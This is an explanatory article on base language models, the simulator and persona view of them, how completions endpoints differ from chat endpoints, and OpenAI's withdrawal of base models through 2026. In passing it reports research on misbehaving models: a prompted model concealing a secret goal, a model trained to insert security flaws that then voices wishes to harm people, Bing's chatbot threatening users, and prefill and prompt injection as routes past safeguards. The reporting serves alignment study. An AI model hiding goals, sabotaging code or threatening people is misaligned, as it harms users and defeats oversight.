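# Withdrawal of base model access and its effect on simulator research

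## What is a base model, and why do researchers of simulation want one?

A base model is a large language model at the end of the first phase of its training, when it has learned only how a piece of text is likely to continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude began as base models, and their developers then trained them further to answer questions and follow instructions. For several years OpenAI also sold access to base models through its API, the paid interface through which outside programs send text to a model. Some researchers preferred these to the assistants. They think of a language model as a simulator, a system that continues any text as its likely author would, and they used base models to study the characters such a system produces, or to stand in for people in surveys and experiments. OpenAI shut down the last base model on its API on September 28, 2026. How much that matters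 to the research depends on what a base model can do that an assistant can't, which is a result of how developers make each one.

### Prediction first, then an assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution:

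P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A base model gives the probability of each possible token coming next in a text, assuming the text came from the same mass of public writing as the training data. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a paragraph or a whole novel.

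Pretraining produces this distribution. Developers run the model over a vast corpus and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The procedure rewards only fit to the corpus, not truth or politeness, but a close fit requires a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it well, a model needs something like the method of long multiplication. A model also needs knowledge of people. The essay includes a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm one. A good continuation of that story depends on what each of them knows and wants.

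Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, or chat-tuned model. According to Marks and colleagues, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies better match their preferences, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and weakening harmful ones.

Suppose a base model and a chat-tuned model are both given the prompt "My landlord won't fix the heating. What are my options?" That line could appear in many kinds of document, and the base model might continue any of them. One run might add details from the tenant, such as "It's been three weeks and we have a toddler, I'm in Ohio if that matters", followed by conflicting advice from strangers about whether to stop paying rent. Another might turn the line into the opening of a magazine column, or the first item on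 a list of questions for a tenants' meeting. The chat-tuned model answers the question. It recommends a written complaint, good records and a call to the local housing authority, in much the same tone on every run.

A base model can also be made to act as an assistant without post-training. Shanahan and colleagues describe a method that takes fewer resources. A program alternates the model's text with the user's, and the text begins with a preamble that introduces a helpful assistant, followed by some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say. Marks and colleagues mention an early version from 2021 whose prompt contained fourteen sample conversations. But the model doesn't reliably stay in the role. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, written by an anonymous former housemate of the researcher janus, recalls that even GPT-4's base model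 was hard to keep in the role of a truly helpful assistant. This difficulty is a large part of why companies turned to post-training and why base models became a tool for specialists.

### The simulator and its characters

The vocabulary of this research comes mainly from janus, a pseudonymous writer who spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022. janus argued that GPT fit none of the few types of AI that people worried about advanced AI had imagined until then. Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Janus' Simulators*, lists these types as the agent, which pursues a goal by itself, the genie, which carries out orders, and the oracle, which answers questions. GPT could produce text in which an agent schemes or an oracle answers questions, then produce something else entirely when given another prompt.

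The essay's central distinction is therefore between the simulator, which is the model run in a loop to generate text, and a simulacrum, which is a character or process that appears in the text. The *Preface* compares the simulator to a program that models a market or an ecosystem. The user supplies the starting conditions, and the program works out one way things might go from there. The same base model can generate a chatroom full of people at cross purposes or a computer's log of stock prices, which has no people in it.

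When a character in a model's output gets a question wrong, the tester has learned something about that character, and a different prompt might have produced a better-informed one. janus found that GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like an online tutorial for Python's sorting function, since the correct list comes next in such a tutorial. The *Preface* reports that prompts of this kind got better results from GPT-3 than OpenAI had published in its paper on the model.

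Shanahan and colleagues took up the idea under the more familiar name of role play, partly to talk about chatbots without crediting them with human minds. They noted that, unlike an actor who has studied one part, a language model doesn't settle on a character in advance. Its output at each moment is compatible with a range of characters, which further text narrows down. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes or no to each guess. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot never chose an object, and each answer only reduced the set of objects consistent with the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is likewise a set of possibilities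 that shrinks as the conversation continues.

They take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to a simulacrum, and they deny that some truer self stands behind the characters. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them, and many people thought this revealed the real model. On the role-play account, the long conversations had overwritten a short description of a polite assistant and moved the text toward stock roles from novels and films, such as the rejected lover.

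Later writers applied the distinction to AI assistants. The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, treated the assistant as a character whose writers had left most of it blank. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist used janus's terms, calling the language model the simulator and the assistant a simulacrum, and argued that most of the assistant's noticeable traits came either from early, perhaps careless, human choices or from the way the model filled in the gaps. Marks and colleagues named the general idea the persona selection model, though they did not claim the idea was original. They use "persona" to mean any character a model has learned to simulate. In their account, a model learns a huge number of personas during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines the one called the Assistant.

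Marks and colleagues give an example that is hard to explain by post-training alone. They started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and left the model to fill in the goal. It filled in making paperclips. They find it very implausible that any part of post-training had encouraged this answer. The more likely source is the pretraining corpus, which includes stories and essays about AI where making paperclips is the standard goal of a runaway machine.

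### Writing the idea as a mixture

A short formula makes the simulator view more exact:

P(text | prompt) = sum over personas of P(persona | prompt) × P(text | persona, prompt)

The probability that a model continues a prompt with a certain text is a weighted average over the personas that might be writing. Each persona's chance of producing the text is weighted by that persona's weight given the prompt. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version of this formula, in which the persona is the speaker's whole hidden state, including mood, beliefs and aims. The training data never label that state, so a model can only infer it from the words.

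As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt asks whether the gas tax should go up, and only three kinds of people could be answering.

| Persona | Chance of "yes" | Weight after the bare question | Weight if the prompt adds "I drive sixty miles to work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Environmental campaigner | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Retired shopkeeper | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
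| All together | | 0.40 "yes" | 0.24 "yes" |

When the prompt contains only the question, the model answers "yes" 40 percent of the time. Adding one sentence about a long drive lowers that to 24 percent. The sentence changes how much weight each persona gets, without changing any persona's opinion. The weights keep changing as the model writes, because each new token becomes part of the prompt for the next one. For example, if a reply opens with a complaint about the price of gas, the rest is more likely to be what a commuter would write.

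In this example, post-training adds a fourth persona, the Assistant, with a weight of 0.97 regardless of the prompt. The Assistant answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and the other three personas share the remaining 0.03, so the overall chance of "yes" is about 59 percent with or without the sentence about the drive. The commuter persona is still in the model, but the model rarely answers as the commuter.

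In this sense, post-training concentrates the persona weights on one character. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict form of the idea, in which each training example is evidence about who is speaking, so personas that would have given the rewarded answer gain weight and the others lose it. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, offered a toy version with two personas, one good and one bad. Hubinger guessed that adding more discussion of misbehaving AI to the pretraining text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four in the odds. The effect of post-training is many orders of magnitude stronger.

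The invented figures are exaggerated in one respect, since a real assistant does adapt its advice to a sixty-mile drive. Kang and colleagues allow for this, arguing that in a chat-tuned model the context still affects such things as the speaker's goals, but the personality has become largely independent of it.

### Two lines of research

People who want base models for simulation want them for two rather different purposes.

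One group studies the simulator itself. They ask which characters a model produces when nobody has specified one, how a few words of prompt select among them, when a character drifts or gives way to another, and how the simulation develops over hundreds of pages. In the terms of the formula, they are studying the persona weights. A chat-tuned model suits this work poorly because its developers have already set those weights. An experimenter who sees the same courteous character under every prompt learns mostly about post-training. These researchers also want to see many continuations from the same point, since a single sample shows only one of many possibilities. janus built an interface called Loom for this purpose.

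Researchers also need base models for comparison. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that said a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model should do. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a script to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which only had to continue the user's sentence, wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. That alone might only reflect, for example, that people who write such messages usually get heads. But over many variants of the test, the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two results roughly equal probability, so the preference came from post-training. This check requires access to both versions of the same model, which Marks and colleagues had at Anthropic.

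The other group uses models in place of people. Social scientists generate synthetic survey respondents and experimental subjects, and engineers generate simulated users to test and train their chatbots. They care about the characters only to the extent that the whole collection resembles a human population. They need each persona's weight to match the share of such people in the real population, and its words to match what such a person would say.

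Kang and colleagues explain why a base model should come close to reproducing the variation in what people write. Pretraining minimizes the model's average surprisal (negative log probability) on human text, which is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the divergence between the model's distribution and the corpus's. With enough data and training, the two distributions converge. If the corpus is also representative of the people being simulated, the model's continuations will vary in the same way as their writing.

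Web text is not a representative sample of people. One commenter on *the void* proposed an AI that simulates a randomly chosen person from the whole world. Another then pointed out that a base model is already something like that, except that it covers only people in the training data, and in very unequal proportions. A base model gives a researcher the range of people who write things down. Simulating a specific population, such as the electorate of Ohio, takes further work, through the prompt or through statistical weighting.

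Most studies describe the person they want to simulate by a few traits, such as age, sex and party, which many people share. Two runs on the same description may give a schoolteacher and a truck driver. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not a model error, because the experimenter has sampled twice from a large group. To keep simulating the same person, the researcher has to add each new trait to the prompt as it emerges, or begin with a long first-person life story that leaves less open. Both methods rely on the context changing the weights the model gives to different personas, an effect that post-training suppresses.

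Most of this second group still uses chat-tuned models and instructs them to play a person of a given description. Kang and colleagues call this practice inaccurate, and in their tests base models predicted human utterances better than chat-tuned models did. They also argue that the field has blamed language models in general for faults that post-training introduced. An earlier paper listed five difficulties in simulating humans, and Kang and colleagues attribute four of them to post-training: lack of diversity, bias, sycophancy and responses that seem alien. That explanation seems too simple for bias, since the pretraining text is itself uneven. They acknowledge that base models are difficult to use. A base model can drift into another kind of document, and over a long conversation it may lose track of the simulated person's goals.

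Withdrawing a model would therefore affect the two groups differently. A pollster can switch to any base model of similar quality and check it against human answers. A researcher who has spent a year charting the characters of one particular model would be studying a different subject if they switched.

### Does the view survive post-training?

Most objections to the simulator view concern how well it applies to the models people actually use. janus described systems trained only on prediction. Chat-tuned models have since gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results instead of giving it text to imitate, and it isn't obvious that "simulator" still describes the resulting models.

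The essay *How does reinforcement learning affect models* distinguishes two kinds of post-training. If a base model can write as rude Larry or as helpful Alice and Bob, training it on examples of good answers makes Larry's style rarer but still available. The essay argues that reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal, does more than choose among existing personas. David Krueger, an AI researcher who commented on *the void*, raised a related worry that some personas may become independent and begin to influence the rest, which would make the simulator view less accurate over time. Even the admiring *Preface* concedes that learning from human feedback "foiled" some of janus's frameworks, and that janus has since turned mainly to chat models.

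The coin-flip result is evidence for the objection, because a pure predictor would have no preference about how a stranger's coin lands. Marks and colleagues report a similar case in which Sonnet 4.5 is given only a heading for instructions on making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, and always changes the subject. They conclude that a chat-tuned model is not purely predictive, and that the strict view of post-training as evidence about the speaker is somewhat too strong.

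They reply that much of the simulator survives post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model might. Researchers who compared the internal workings of models before and after post-training found mostly the same components. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of the components they could identify were new.

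The most telling evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code. The model also began to produce text about wanting to harm people, as if it had learned what sort of character would write such code. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for the flawed code, the model did not produce such text. The code was essentially the same in both cases and only what it implied about the speaker differed, which is hard to explain without something like a persona.

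It is unclear how long this will hold. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give a model more room to develop goals that belong to no persona. They had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that was only their impression. The account is also difficult to refute because it can easily be stretched to fit the evidence. For example, the coin flip can be explained as the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters.

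These complications come from post-training, which a base model has not had. If reinforcement learning does turn a simulator into something else, researchers can't study simulators by studying assistants, and they need base models more than they did in 2022.

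## What can a researcher do with a completions endpoint that a chat endpoint does not allow?

A researcher studying a base model as a simulator has to control the exact text it continues. Companies sell access to models through endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests, and an endpoint's design limits what text the model can be given. A completions endpoint takes raw text and returns a continuation, while a chat endpoint takes a list of messages and returns the next one. OpenAI opened its completions endpoint in June 2020 and its chat endpoint in March 2023, so the early work on simulators with GPT-3 all used the completions endpoint.

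### The same text, sent two ways

Suppose a researcher wants to hear how commuters talk about the gas tax, and writes the opening of some minutes:

> Minutes of the Millbrook town meeting, March 14. Item 3: the proposed rise in the gas tax. Mrs. Doyle, who drives sixty miles to work, said

On a completions endpoint, the researcher's program sends this text as the prompt, along with a model name and a few settings, such as a maximum length. The server splits the text into tokens and gives them to the model with nothing added. The model then writes until it reaches the maximum length or a stop string chosen by the researcher. According to OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its endpoint, the reply contains the new text, the reason it ended and, on request, the log probabilities of the tokens. Nothing separates the prompt from the continuation, so the new text begins with Mrs.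 Doyle's words.

On a chat endpoint, the program sends the same text as the content of a message with the role "user". The server puts the message into a chat template, a fixed pattern of role markers that the developers also used in post-training. Each company has its own markers, but the string that reaches the model is roughly this:

> (start of the user's turn) Minutes of the Millbrook town meeting, March 14. Item 3: the proposed rise in the gas tax. Mrs. Doyle, who drives sixty miles to work, said (end of the user's turn) (start of the assistant's turn)

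A system message with general instructions often comes before all this. The next token now begins the Assistant's reply to somebody who has pasted in half a sentence. The Assistant may finish the minutes or ask what the user wants done with them, but the Assistant is writing in both cases. In terms of the persona formula, the last marker is very strong evidence that the Assistant speaks next, regardless of what is written about Mrs. Doyle in the minutes.

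The chat format also restricts who can take part in a conversation. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its chat endpoint, explains that Claude models train on alternating user and assistant turns, and that the endpoint merges consecutive user messages into one. To simulate a town meeting with five speakers, a researcher has to put several of them in one message or ask the Assistant to play them.

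OpenAI argued in July 2023 that the chat format's structured prompts often gave better results and lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which text from a third party contains instructions that the model may follow. Separate roles keep that text apart from the developer's instructions. A company running a customer service bot needs this separation, but a simulation researcher usually wants the prompt and the continuation to be one document.

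### Starting a document and letting it run

Instead of minutes, the researcher could have opened with a magazine interview, the first page of a court transcript, or three posts from a truckers' forum. Each kind of document implies who is speaking, to whom and how politely. If two posters in a forum thread have already sworn at each other, the third poster is likely to be ruder than the author of a letter to the editor.

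A base model also keeps writing after Mrs. Doyle has finished, adding the chair's answer, the next speaker and perhaps a procedural dispute. Researchers can use this text to study how the model switches from one character to another. A researcher who wants to play one of the characters can use a stop string. OpenAI's endpoint accepted up to four, so a program could halt whenever the text reached "The chair replied", let the researcher write the chair's words, and send back the longer document.

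The completions endpoint also accepted requests with no prompt. The model then started from the separator used between documents in training and wrote as if beginning a new document. By collecting many such samples, a researcher could see which documents and voices the model produced by default. The closest equivalent on a chat endpoint is to send a greeting, which the Assistant simply returns.

Two of Anthropic's experiments described earlier depended on this kind of control. In the coin-flip test, the model finished a user's message. An outsider can't run that test through an ordinary chat endpoint, because the endpoint closes the user's turn before the model writes anything. The experiment in which Claude Opus 4 filled in paperclips as its secret goal only required the researchers to begin the model's reply.

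### Sampling, branching and ranking

OpenAI's completions endpoint could return up to 128 continuations of one prompt in one request, so a researcher could read a hundred versions of Mrs. Doyle's speech and count how many opposed the tax.

Loom, an interface built by janus, organizes continuations as a tree. The user might generate four continuations of a passage, pick one, and generate four more from its end. The others stay in the tree, where the user can return to them later. With four continuations at each step, a complete tree five steps deep contains 4⁵ = 1,024 paths. Users call the practice "looming", and *Getting Started with Base Models*, an undated community guide, recommends a plugin for doing it in the note-taking program Obsidian.

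Since the prompt is only text, a branch can start anywhere, even in the middle of a sentence. If the text reads "Mrs. Doyle said she would accept the tax if the county ran a bus", the researcher can cut it after "if" and see what other conditions the model generates. Cutting it earlier, after "said she would", might produce outright opposition. Comparing the two sets of continuations shows how far the words between the cuts had settled her character. Chat users can regenerate a whole reply, as in the game of twenty questions, but they usually can't branch from a point inside it.

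A path that someone picks by hand is not a random sample, though. Choosing one of four passages adds at most two bits of information, so fifty such choices add at most 100 bits. A remarkable story made this way shows that the model can produce one with a reader's help. To learn how often it would do so alone, the researcher has to keep every branch or choose among them at random.

With another setting, the endpoint could generate up to 20 candidates and return the one with the highest log probability per token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is a sum, and dividing that sum by the number of tokens keeps long texts from ranking lower just because they are long. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, while two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of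 0.09. The endpoint would return the ten-token text because its log probability per token is higher, even though the two-token text is more likely overall.

Ranking is useful when a researcher already has several statements and wants to know which one a given character would be most likely to make. It is a poor way to simulate a population, because it favors predictable speech. If twenty simulated commuters each say the most typical thing for a commuter, they will be less varied than a real crowd.

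### Reading a probability in one call

If a prompt ends with a yes-or-no question and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, the endpoint returns the natural logarithm of 0.30, about −1.204, which the researcher converts back to a probability. This measurement takes one call and has no sampling error.

Without log probabilities, the researcher has to ask the question many times and count. The standard error of a share p estimated from n independent samples is

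√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true probability is 0.3, the standard error with 100 samples is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046, so a 95 percent interval would typically run from 0.21 to 0.39. Increasing the number of samples tenfold, to 1,000, reduces the standard error only about threefold, to about 0.014, and narrows the interval to between 0.27 and 0.33.

Comparing two prompts takes many more samples. If an extra sentence about the drive to work raises the answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.32, the researcher needs about 4,300 samples from each prompt for the difference to be twice its standard error. Two calls with log probabilities would measure it exactly. Sampling can also miss rare answers, since one with a probability of 0.001 would be missing from 100 samples about nine times out of ten.

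Log probabilities still need some interpretation. OpenAI's completions endpoint listed no more than the five most likely tokens, plus the one it had sampled, so a rare answer could be missing from the list. An answer can also start in several ways ("yes", "Yes", "yeah"), and the researcher has to add their probabilities together. Some of the probability may go to neither answer. If "yes" has 0.30, "no" has 0.45 and openings such as "well" or "that depends" have the remaining 0.25, then "yes" makes up 40 percent of the clear answers. Whether to compare 30 or 40 percent with a real poll depends on how the pollster treated people who wouldn't give a clear answer.

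To find the probability of a phrase such as "strongly agree", the researcher multiplies the probability of the first word by the probability of the second given the first. The same method can score a sentence that a real person wrote. OpenAI's endpoint had an "echo" option that returned the prompt along with the completion, and with the GPT-3 base models a researcher could also get log probabilities for the prompt's tokens. This lets a researcher test whether a persona description makes a person's actual words more likely. Open-ended questions still require sampling, because a paragraph of opinion has too many possible wordings to score them all.

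### The endpoint doesn't determine the model

A completions endpoint can serve models that are not base models. In the sample request on OpenAI's reference page, the prompt is "Say this is a test" and the reply is "This is indeed a test", which is how a model that follows instructions would respond. A base model might instead have continued the prompt as if it were part of a software manual.

The model in that sample is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI released it for the completions endpoint in the chat era and trained it in much the same way as text-davinci-003, an earlier instruction-tuned model. It accepted raw text without role markers, but post-training had already changed its output distribution. The same endpoint also served davinci-002, a GPT base model. OpenAI's model page, *davinci-002*, says that the GPT base models are not trained to follow instructions.

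| | Completions endpoint | Chat endpoint or interface |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | davinci-002 | The 2021 assistant that Anthropic made from a prompt with fourteen sample conversations |
| Chat-tuned model | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Claude Fable 5.2 |

A paper whose method section mentions only "the completions API" may have tested either a base model or an instruction-tuned model such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and results from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are not evidence about base models.

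### What closed APIs return in 2026

OpenAI's reference page still lists three models for the completions endpoint: davinci-002, the smaller base model babbage-002, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A list that a developer posted under *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. The current general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take messages, so researchers can keep working in the older way only to the extent that each company permits it inside the chat format.

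The most useful concession was prefill, which let a developer write the beginning of the Assistant's reply and have the model continue it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a "unique ability" of Claude and recommended it for keeping a character consistent in role play. A researcher could start the reply with Mrs. Doyle's first few words so that the Assistant could not add a preamble. Anthropic removed prefill starting with the Claude 4.6 models, according to an essay on API design reprinted by O'Reilly, a technical publisher. Requests that use prefill on Claude Fable 5.2 return an error. Claude Opus 4.5 predates the change, but Anthropic will retire it on January 22, 2027. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* also lists an error for any request whose last turn belongs to the model, and Google Cloud's migration guide tells developers to remove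 prefilled turns before moving to Gemini 4.

Anthropic has never returned log probabilities, according to the O'Reilly essay. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer posting as J_Kvt later found that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). According to the reply on Google's forum, this was intended and the 3 series no longer returned them, but the reply didn't cover Gemini 4. Since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so a new research group can't use those models instead.

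OpenAI still provides log probabilities on some models, but its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to request them only when reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Even where the feature exists, it can be unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.2 returned one likely token at each position but gave a server error when they asked for two or more.

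A reasoning model's log probabilities would be less useful even if they were available. Suppose the model reasons to "yes" in three runs out of ten and to "no" in the other seven. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.30, but the reasoning in each run settles the answer before the model writes it, so any one call would report a probability close to 1 or close to 0. To recover the 0.30, the researcher would still have to average over many sampled runs.

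Sampling has become more awkward too. In its guide, Google tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to stop asking for more than one response per request, so 1,000 samples take 1,000 requests. Most of the newest models also restrict temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. Anthropic returns an error for any value but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted value for that model. Researchers can still sample from the model's own distribution, which is what a temperature of 1 does, but they can't flatten one that looks too narrow. AWS also warns that developers must send back earlier turns of a Fable 5.1 conversation unchanged, because the model's saved reasoning is tied to them. Someone looming with it could start two branches from the same point, but would get an error after editing an earlier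 turn.

The O'Reilly essay accepts that companies have reasons for these restrictions, since log probabilities make it easier to train a rival model on the outputs and prefill gives attackers another way past safeguards. It still calls the restrictions a policy choice, because the model computes these probabilities anyway and returning them would cost almost nothing. Among these current models, the closest match to the old completions endpoint is probably one like GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off. A researcher can read its probabilities directly, but they are the probabilities of what the Assistant will say next.

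## When and why were public base models withdrawn?

OpenAI withdrew its base models over three and a half years. It closed the most capable one to the public in March 2023 with three days' notice, and shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. Two smaller replacements remained available until September 2026. OpenAI gave reasons each time, but none was specific to base models. It treated the models as old products that few customers still used.

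The table is based on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists the models the company retires. The last two prices come from OpenAI's *babbage-002* page and the matching page for davinci-002. OpenAI uses "deprecation" for the announcement that it will retire a model and "shutdown" for the date when the model becomes unavailable.

| Base model | Price per million tokens | Shutdown | Replacement OpenAI recommends |
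|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | $20.00 | January 4, 2024 | davinci-002 |
| curie | $2.00 | January 4, 2024 | davinci-002 |
| babbage | $0.50 | January 4, 2024 | babbage-002 |
| ada | $0.40 | January 4, 2024 | babbage-002 |
| code-davinci-002 | Free beta | March 23, 2023 and January 4, 2024 | gpt-4o (first date), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (second date) |
| davinci-002 | $2.00 | September 28, 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |
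| babbage-002 | $0.40 | September 28, 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |

### GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 base model

OpenAI opened its API on June 11, 2020, as a private beta with a "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). It offered GPT-3 in four sizes, from ada, the smallest, to davinci, which had the full 175 billion parameters. Customers never received the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its research, that most organizations couldn't afford to run models this large, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. After a company publishes a model's weights, it can't restrict who uses them. Because no customer had a copy of the weights, OpenAI was later able to withdraw the models altogether.

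OpenAI released a stronger base model, code-davinci-002, under a misleading name that suggested it was only for code. It was the most capable model in Codex, OpenAI's family of models for writing code, which had been in a free, limited beta since 2021. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (March 2023) identifies it as the base of the whole GPT-3.5 series and reports that its training data combined ordinary language with billions of lines of public source code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from it using a method called FeedME, and then made text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of outputs.

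This lineage explains why simulator researchers called code-davinci-002 "the GPT-3.5 base model". It was the only member of the series without post-training, although the names of the "text" models sound more like those of general-purpose language models. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, an undated post for AI safety researchers and creative writers, uses the phrase and warns that the text-davinci models are not base models. The programmer Simon Willison described Codex differently, as a variant of GPT-3 fine-tuned for code. Both descriptions can be correct, because further training on code still only teaches a model to predict the next token and doesn't give it an assistant's role. OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 among its retired models under the heading "Base GPT models".

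For a while, anyone with access could send the same prompt to three related models and see what each stage of post-training had changed. Few people understood this at the time. The name GPT-3.5 became public only when OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers, and until then outsiders assumed that text-davinci-002 was a version of GPT-3. janus had told people for months that the model's odd behavior came from reinforcement learning on human feedback. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported learning from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't trained it that way, and apologized for spreading the error. A commenter there used the new index to explain FeedME, which meant supervised training on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

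### Three days' notice

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced by email that it would discontinue Codex on March 23. Users pasted the email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI said that its newest GPT-3.5 models were now good enough at coding tasks to replace Codex, and that dropping it would let the company invest more in its latest models. It advised all users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

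That advice was reasonable for people who used Codex to write code, though several people in the thread disagreed. One had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which fit within code-davinci-002's limit of about 8,000 but not GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4,096. Another found the newer model too heavily fine-tuned for a particular purpose. The advice didn't help simulator researchers, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a chat-tuned model on a chat endpoint.

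Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that people had been using Codex for "all sorts of other purposes" and thought the short notice would damage trust in OpenAI as a platform. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on recent work in prompt engineering in a notebook that called code-davinci-002, complained on Twitter that results in that field would now be much harder to reproduce. Someone else in the thread called code-davinci-002 the best GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 model for many natural language and coding tasks.

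OpenAI first replied that Codex, unlike its widely available models, had always been a free, limited beta with strict limits on use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Sam Altman, the chief executive, then partly reversed the decision, writing that OpenAI hadn't realized how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. It did so through an application programme.

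This reversal is the most likely explanation for the two shutdown dates that OpenAI's list gives for code-davinci-002. The list gives March 23, 2023 under "Codex models" and January 4, 2024 under "Base GPT models". OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The first date probably marks the end of the public beta, and the second the planned end of the remaining access. The model was still running between those dates, because OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on June 2 and reports that the model had recovered.

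The list also doesn't reliably show what OpenAI told people at the time, because the company revises old entries. The March 2023 entry now recommends gpt-4o, which didn't exist until 2024, as the replacement for Codex. OpenAI's July 2023 post, from which the January date is supposed to come, doesn't include code-davinci-002 among the models to be retired. OpenAI may have added it to that group later.

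According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, cloud customers who had set up code-davinci-002 before July 6, 2023 could keep using it until July 2024. Microsoft grouped the model with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under GPT-3.5, and later recorded its retirement date as June 14, 2024. A paper that reports using code-davinci-002 in the spring of 2024 may therefore have identified the model correctly.

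### The plan of July 2023

On July 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its older completion models in six months. The completions endpoint would stay open, but the company labeled it "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models there publicly. The lack of planned releases probably mattered more to simulator research than any single shutdown, because it meant that customers shouldn't expect access to GPT-4's base model. GPT-4 had just become available to all paying API customers, but on the chat endpoint.

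OpenAI provided two replacement base models, davinci-002 for users of davinci and curie, and babbage-002 for users of babbage and ada. Under the plan, requests for any of the four old models would automatically go to the replacement from January 4, 2024. A company that used davinci to sort emails might not have noticed the switch, but a researcher studying the characters that davinci produced would have been studying a different model without getting an error. Logs from December and January would show the same model name, so only the dates would distinguish the two models' results.

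Users of the instruction-tuned models had to switch their programs to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by hand. OpenAI also listed that instruction-tuned model as the replacement for code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model. From January 2024, the public API had no base model from the GPT-3.5 generation or later.

Researchers also lost the versions of the GPT-3 models that they had trained themselves. Suppose a political scientist had fine-tuned davinci on several thousand interview transcripts to continue interviews as those respondents would. The fine-tuned version stopped working on January 4, along with davinci. The political scientist could repeat the training on davinci-002, but would have to check the new simulated respondents against the human data again. OpenAI acknowledged that such migrations were difficult and promised support.

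The new models were almost certainly smaller than the best of the old ones. OpenAI priced davinci-002 at $2 per million tokens, the old price of curie and a tenth of davinci's. Microsoft's model catalogue describes davinci-002 as a smaller and faster model. It could read 16,384 tokens, twice as many as code-davinci-002, so it suited long documents better. Whether a smaller model is a worse simulator depends on the task. Because davinci-002 was also newer than davinci, its price and size alone don't show that it was weaker at everything.

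### The last two models

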